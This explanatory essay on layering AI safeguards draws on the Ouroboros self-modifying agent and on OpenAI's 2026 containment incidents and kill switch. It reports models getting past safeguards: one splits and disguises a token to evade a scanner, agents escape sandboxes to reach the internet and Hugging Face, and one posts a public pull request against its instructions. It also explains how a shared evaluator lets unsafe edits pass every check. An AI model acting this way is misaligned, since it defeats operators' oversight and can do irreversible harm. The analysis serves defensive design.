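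Some harms happen too fast for any response. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) examines the protection of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It divides the response time into the time needed to detect a fault, evaluate it, transmit a signal, operate the equipment and bring the machine to a safe state. Some faults can push the machine into an unacceptable state within one or a few turns of the beam around the ring, each taking about 90 microseconds. These faults need extremely fast hardware, and some other failures happen too fast for any system to detect them and act. Similarly, if an agent sends a password to an outside server, the password has left by the time an alarm goes off, so the only useful safeguard is one that was already blocking the connection.

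### How failures combine

Suppose a preventive barrier works against 90% of attempted unsafe changes. Strictly, a barrier either rules out a behaviour or it doesn't, so the 90% here is how often the assumptions behind it hold. A detector catches 80% of the changes that get through, and the operator successfully corrects 90% of those. The share of attempts that end uncorrected is

$$0.1\times(1-0.8\times 0.9)=0.028$$

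or 2.8%. The operator can correct only what the detector finds, so even perfect correction would lower this only to 2%.

The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a shared cause defeats all three in 5% of cases, the result is

$$0.05+0.95\times 0.028\approx 0.077$$

or about 7.7%, and most of the remaining risk now comes from the shared cause. Improving the detector from 80% to 95% would reduce the total to 6.4%. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would reduce it to 5.2%. These percentages are invented, but an operator with similar ones should look for shared causes before buying a better detector.

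Prevention, detection and correction can all fail together if they rely on a single evaluator. Suppose the gate uses the evaluator's scores to admit changes, the monitor watches for falling scores, and the operator uses the same scores to choose a version to restore. An edit that inflates the scores can then pass the gate, avoid triggering an alarm and make a contaminated version look like the best one to restore. A second evaluator, with its own code and data, would at least give different scores, which someone could investigate.

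Relying on one model for every review has a similar effect. If the model that writes an edit also approves it, reads the logs and inspects the restored version, a flaw it tends to overlook can pass every check. Using a different model for one of these jobs helps if the two tend to miss different flaws. An ordinary program is better for simple checks, such as confirming that a protected file has not changed.

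Prevention, detection and correction can also fail together if operators use one set of credentials for everything. If one account can write to the agent's code, the execution log and the archive, anyone who obtains its password can introduce a change, erase the evidence and delete the clean versions. Separate accounts for the log and the archive reduce this risk and take little effort to set up.

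A persistent agent may defeat several safeguards even when the design has no such flaw. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the complete token never appeared in the text.

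A barrier that stops 90% of attempts will stop all of ten independent attempts only 35% of the time. The 2.8% in the example is a rate per attempt, so the rate per task may be far higher. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can interrupt it. When the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. OpenAI already knew about these situations, so the safeguards may do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour.

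### Ouroboros and its deployed agent, Hope

Ouroboros, a coding agent that changes its own prompts, tools and core code, is one of the few self-modifying systems that have combined all three categories over months of real use. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes the agent and Hope, a copy that has been running since February 2026. By August 6, after 161 days, Hope had communicated with about 3,600 people through web chat, voice calls, email and four other channels. People can report faults and suggest changes, but Hope decides which ones to pursue.

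Each change enters the system through a commit, a recorded set of edits to the code repository. The table sorts the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Behaviour it addresses | Category | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected files | Editing the agent's written constitution or the files that govern review | Prevention, if the guards cover every route | Edits to all other files |
| Review of each commit by several models | An unsafe edit entering the core code | Detection before adoption | Unsafe edits that the reviewers approve |
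| Fingerprint of the edit, taken before and after review | Altering an edit once review has begun | Prevention | Any harm in the edit as reviewed |
| Spending cap held outside the agent | Spending beyond the limit | Prevention | Harmful spending within the limit |
| Rollback | Continued use of a bad version | Correction of the repository | Messages already sent |
| Emergency stop | Further action after the operator's command | The first step of a correction | Everything done before the command |

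The owner's settings can change which category a safeguard belongs to. In the "advanced" mode, the agent can make ordinary edits but cannot write to the protected files. In the "pro" mode, it may edit protected files if the reviewers agree, so the barrier becomes an admission gate and is subject to the same errors as other such gates. Another setting determines how much the reviewers see. They always read the altered lines, but at the "low" setting nobody checks the edit against the rest of the repository. A reviewer might then approve removing one safeguard without noticing that an earlier edit had removed its backup.

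Two design choices avoid problems that other systems have had. Restoring an earlier reviewed version does not require a new review, so a committee of models cannot block a repair, as one did in Roesner and Kohno's experiment with SICA. The emergency stop works without the agent's cooperation because a supervising program reads the command before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes. Operators' authority to shut down the agent is also written into the constitution, but that alone would only discourage the agent from resisting.

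Members of the public cannot directly trigger a commit, a restart or a shell command, but they can persuade Hope that a change is a good idea. For example, after people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope traced the fault and added a guard against duplicates. Someone could suggest a harmful change in the same way. If Hope accepted it and the change touched no protected file, review would be the main obstacle left.

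The agent wrote 94.2% of the 1,085 self-modification commits in Hope's record up to August. The commits averaged one every 3.6 hours, close to the DGM's pace, so a person who read them weekly would face about 47 at a time. Models therefore do most of the checking, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that these models can share blind spots with the agent.

The reported figures are 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing and a "recent" block rate of 63.5%. If each commit corresponds to one approved attempt, that rate cannot apply to the whole period, because only about 556 attempts would have passed, which is fewer than the number of commits. Either the reviewers became stricter or the attempt and commit counts measure different things.

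The block rate also does not measure safety. A reviewer may block an edit because it is clumsy or breaks a test, and the figures do not separate these cases from dangerous ones. They also omit the share of unsafe edits that the reviewers approved and the number of blocked edits that the agent revised and resubmitted. Each resubmission gives a flaw another chance to get through. The researchers could estimate the share of flaws that reviewers catch by planting known flaws in some proposals and counting how many are caught.

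In the most interesting incident, something deleted nearly all the files in a working copy that held uncommitted changes, and a rescue mechanism already in the system preserved the work before an operator reset the system. This was useful here, but the same mechanism could also save uncommitted work that an operator wants to discard because it is unsafe. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that the agent's own recovery tools may evolve, but that the supervising program must keep the power to halt, replace or roll back the agent. They report no case in which the agent resisted shutdown, though they do not say how often an operator shut it down.

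Isolation is a weaker part of the design. In some older benchmark runs, Ouroboros had access to the operator's home directory, and repeated attempts at a task could leave files on the operator's real desktop. Later versions use separate folders, but Razzhigaev and colleagues say complete isolation would need a stronger sandbox.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after a research model escaped containment while being trained. The incident is a useful test of how quickly a large laboratory responds, although the model was not rewriting itself.

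Two months earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure that followed in August. Automated monitors were to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the run.

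On September 20 an agent in training found a gap in its network filter and reached a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. The response took about five times as long as the August procedure allowed, although detection took only half the allowed time.

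OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI still paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it repaired and tested the controls that block internet access, and it abandoned training the model involved. Training resumed on October 1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

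In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* presented a faster way to stop a run, using a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output for that job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check there, rather than in the code for individual experiments, because many teams write that code and change it often. If Control Room fails, the models refuse every request.

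The race formula gives an idea of how much this could help. If detection takes 15 minutes on average and harm takes an hour, an operator with a response time of two and a half hours has about a 7% chance of acting before the harm occurs. An instant alarm would raise that chance only to 8%, while cutting the response time to 35 seconds instead would raise it to 79%.

That figure is too high if a person still has to decide whether to stop the run. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction. If someone deliberates for half an hour first, the chance falls to 48%. When an alert is serious enough, the monitor can send the instruction itself. Some of these stops will be false alarms, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many. But staff can restart a paused run, so it makes sense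 to stop one on fairly weak evidence.

Stopping a job may also leave its program running without the model, so the operator of a self-modifying agent would have to end its processes too, as the emergency stop in Ouroboros does.

OpenAI also strengthened prevention by removing live internet access from frontier training. After the July break-in, it had kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that agents OpenAI used to test these services found vulnerabilities in almost all of them. Some of the connections that detection depended on had therefore weakened prevention. Logging can avoid this problem if data can travel only outwards, to a machine with no internet connection.

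OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using different safeguards at different stages. During training, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees or customers use the model for real work, the model needs more access, and the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This is reasonable, but it means the company relaxes its strictest restrictions just as the possible harms become harder to undo.

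### Choosing between them

Irreversible harms need prevention. If a harm is reversible and someone will notice it, detection and correction may be enough. A DGM operator can let the system try an edit that might break its file editor, because the fault appears in the next test and the old version is still in the archive. The operator should not give the system a network connection and rely on a monitor to detect data theft.

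Correction can be relied on only when a change is both reversible and noticed soon enough. A masked deletion, which removes a spare safeguard, is easy to reverse but may go unnoticed for months because it has no visible effect.

Response speed also matters, because a monitor can sometimes interrupt an irreversible harm before it is complete. For example, copying a very large file out of a system might take a day, which leaves time to stop most of it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* warns that the margin for uncertainty shrinks as the ratio of response time to available time approaches one. If the harm takes an hour and the response takes 50 minutes, the margin is only ten minutes, which is a weak reason to omit a barrier.

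The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which harms are reversible. For example, OpenAI's long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found an improvement and had instructions to post its results only on the company's Slack, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit results through a pull request, a public proposal to change shared code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted a pull request.

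OpenAI closed this pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 built on the method when another company tested the model on the same contest. This did no serious harm because the post contained only a better way to train a small model. If it had contained a password or a dangerous method, closing the pull request would not have stopped people from using what they had already seen.

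An operator can avoid part of this problem by asking where an effect goes instead of judging how serious it will be. Changes to files in a sealed container are usually reversible. Once a message, payment, publication or copy has left the systems the operator controls, someone else may act on it, so the operator should treat it as irreversible. This will sometimes be too cautious, for example with a test message to a colleague. But too much caution leads to a delay or a lost improvement, while treating an irreversible effect as reversible may do permanent harm.

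A delay can also make an action reversible for a while. If the system holds each outgoing email for an hour, a monitor has that hour to cancel it. The same applies to a new version that has to wait before other teams can install it. Neither delay helps if the agent finds another way out, as the model in the speedrun did. Allowing only the few connections the agent needs is therefore safer than trying to list and block every dangerous one.
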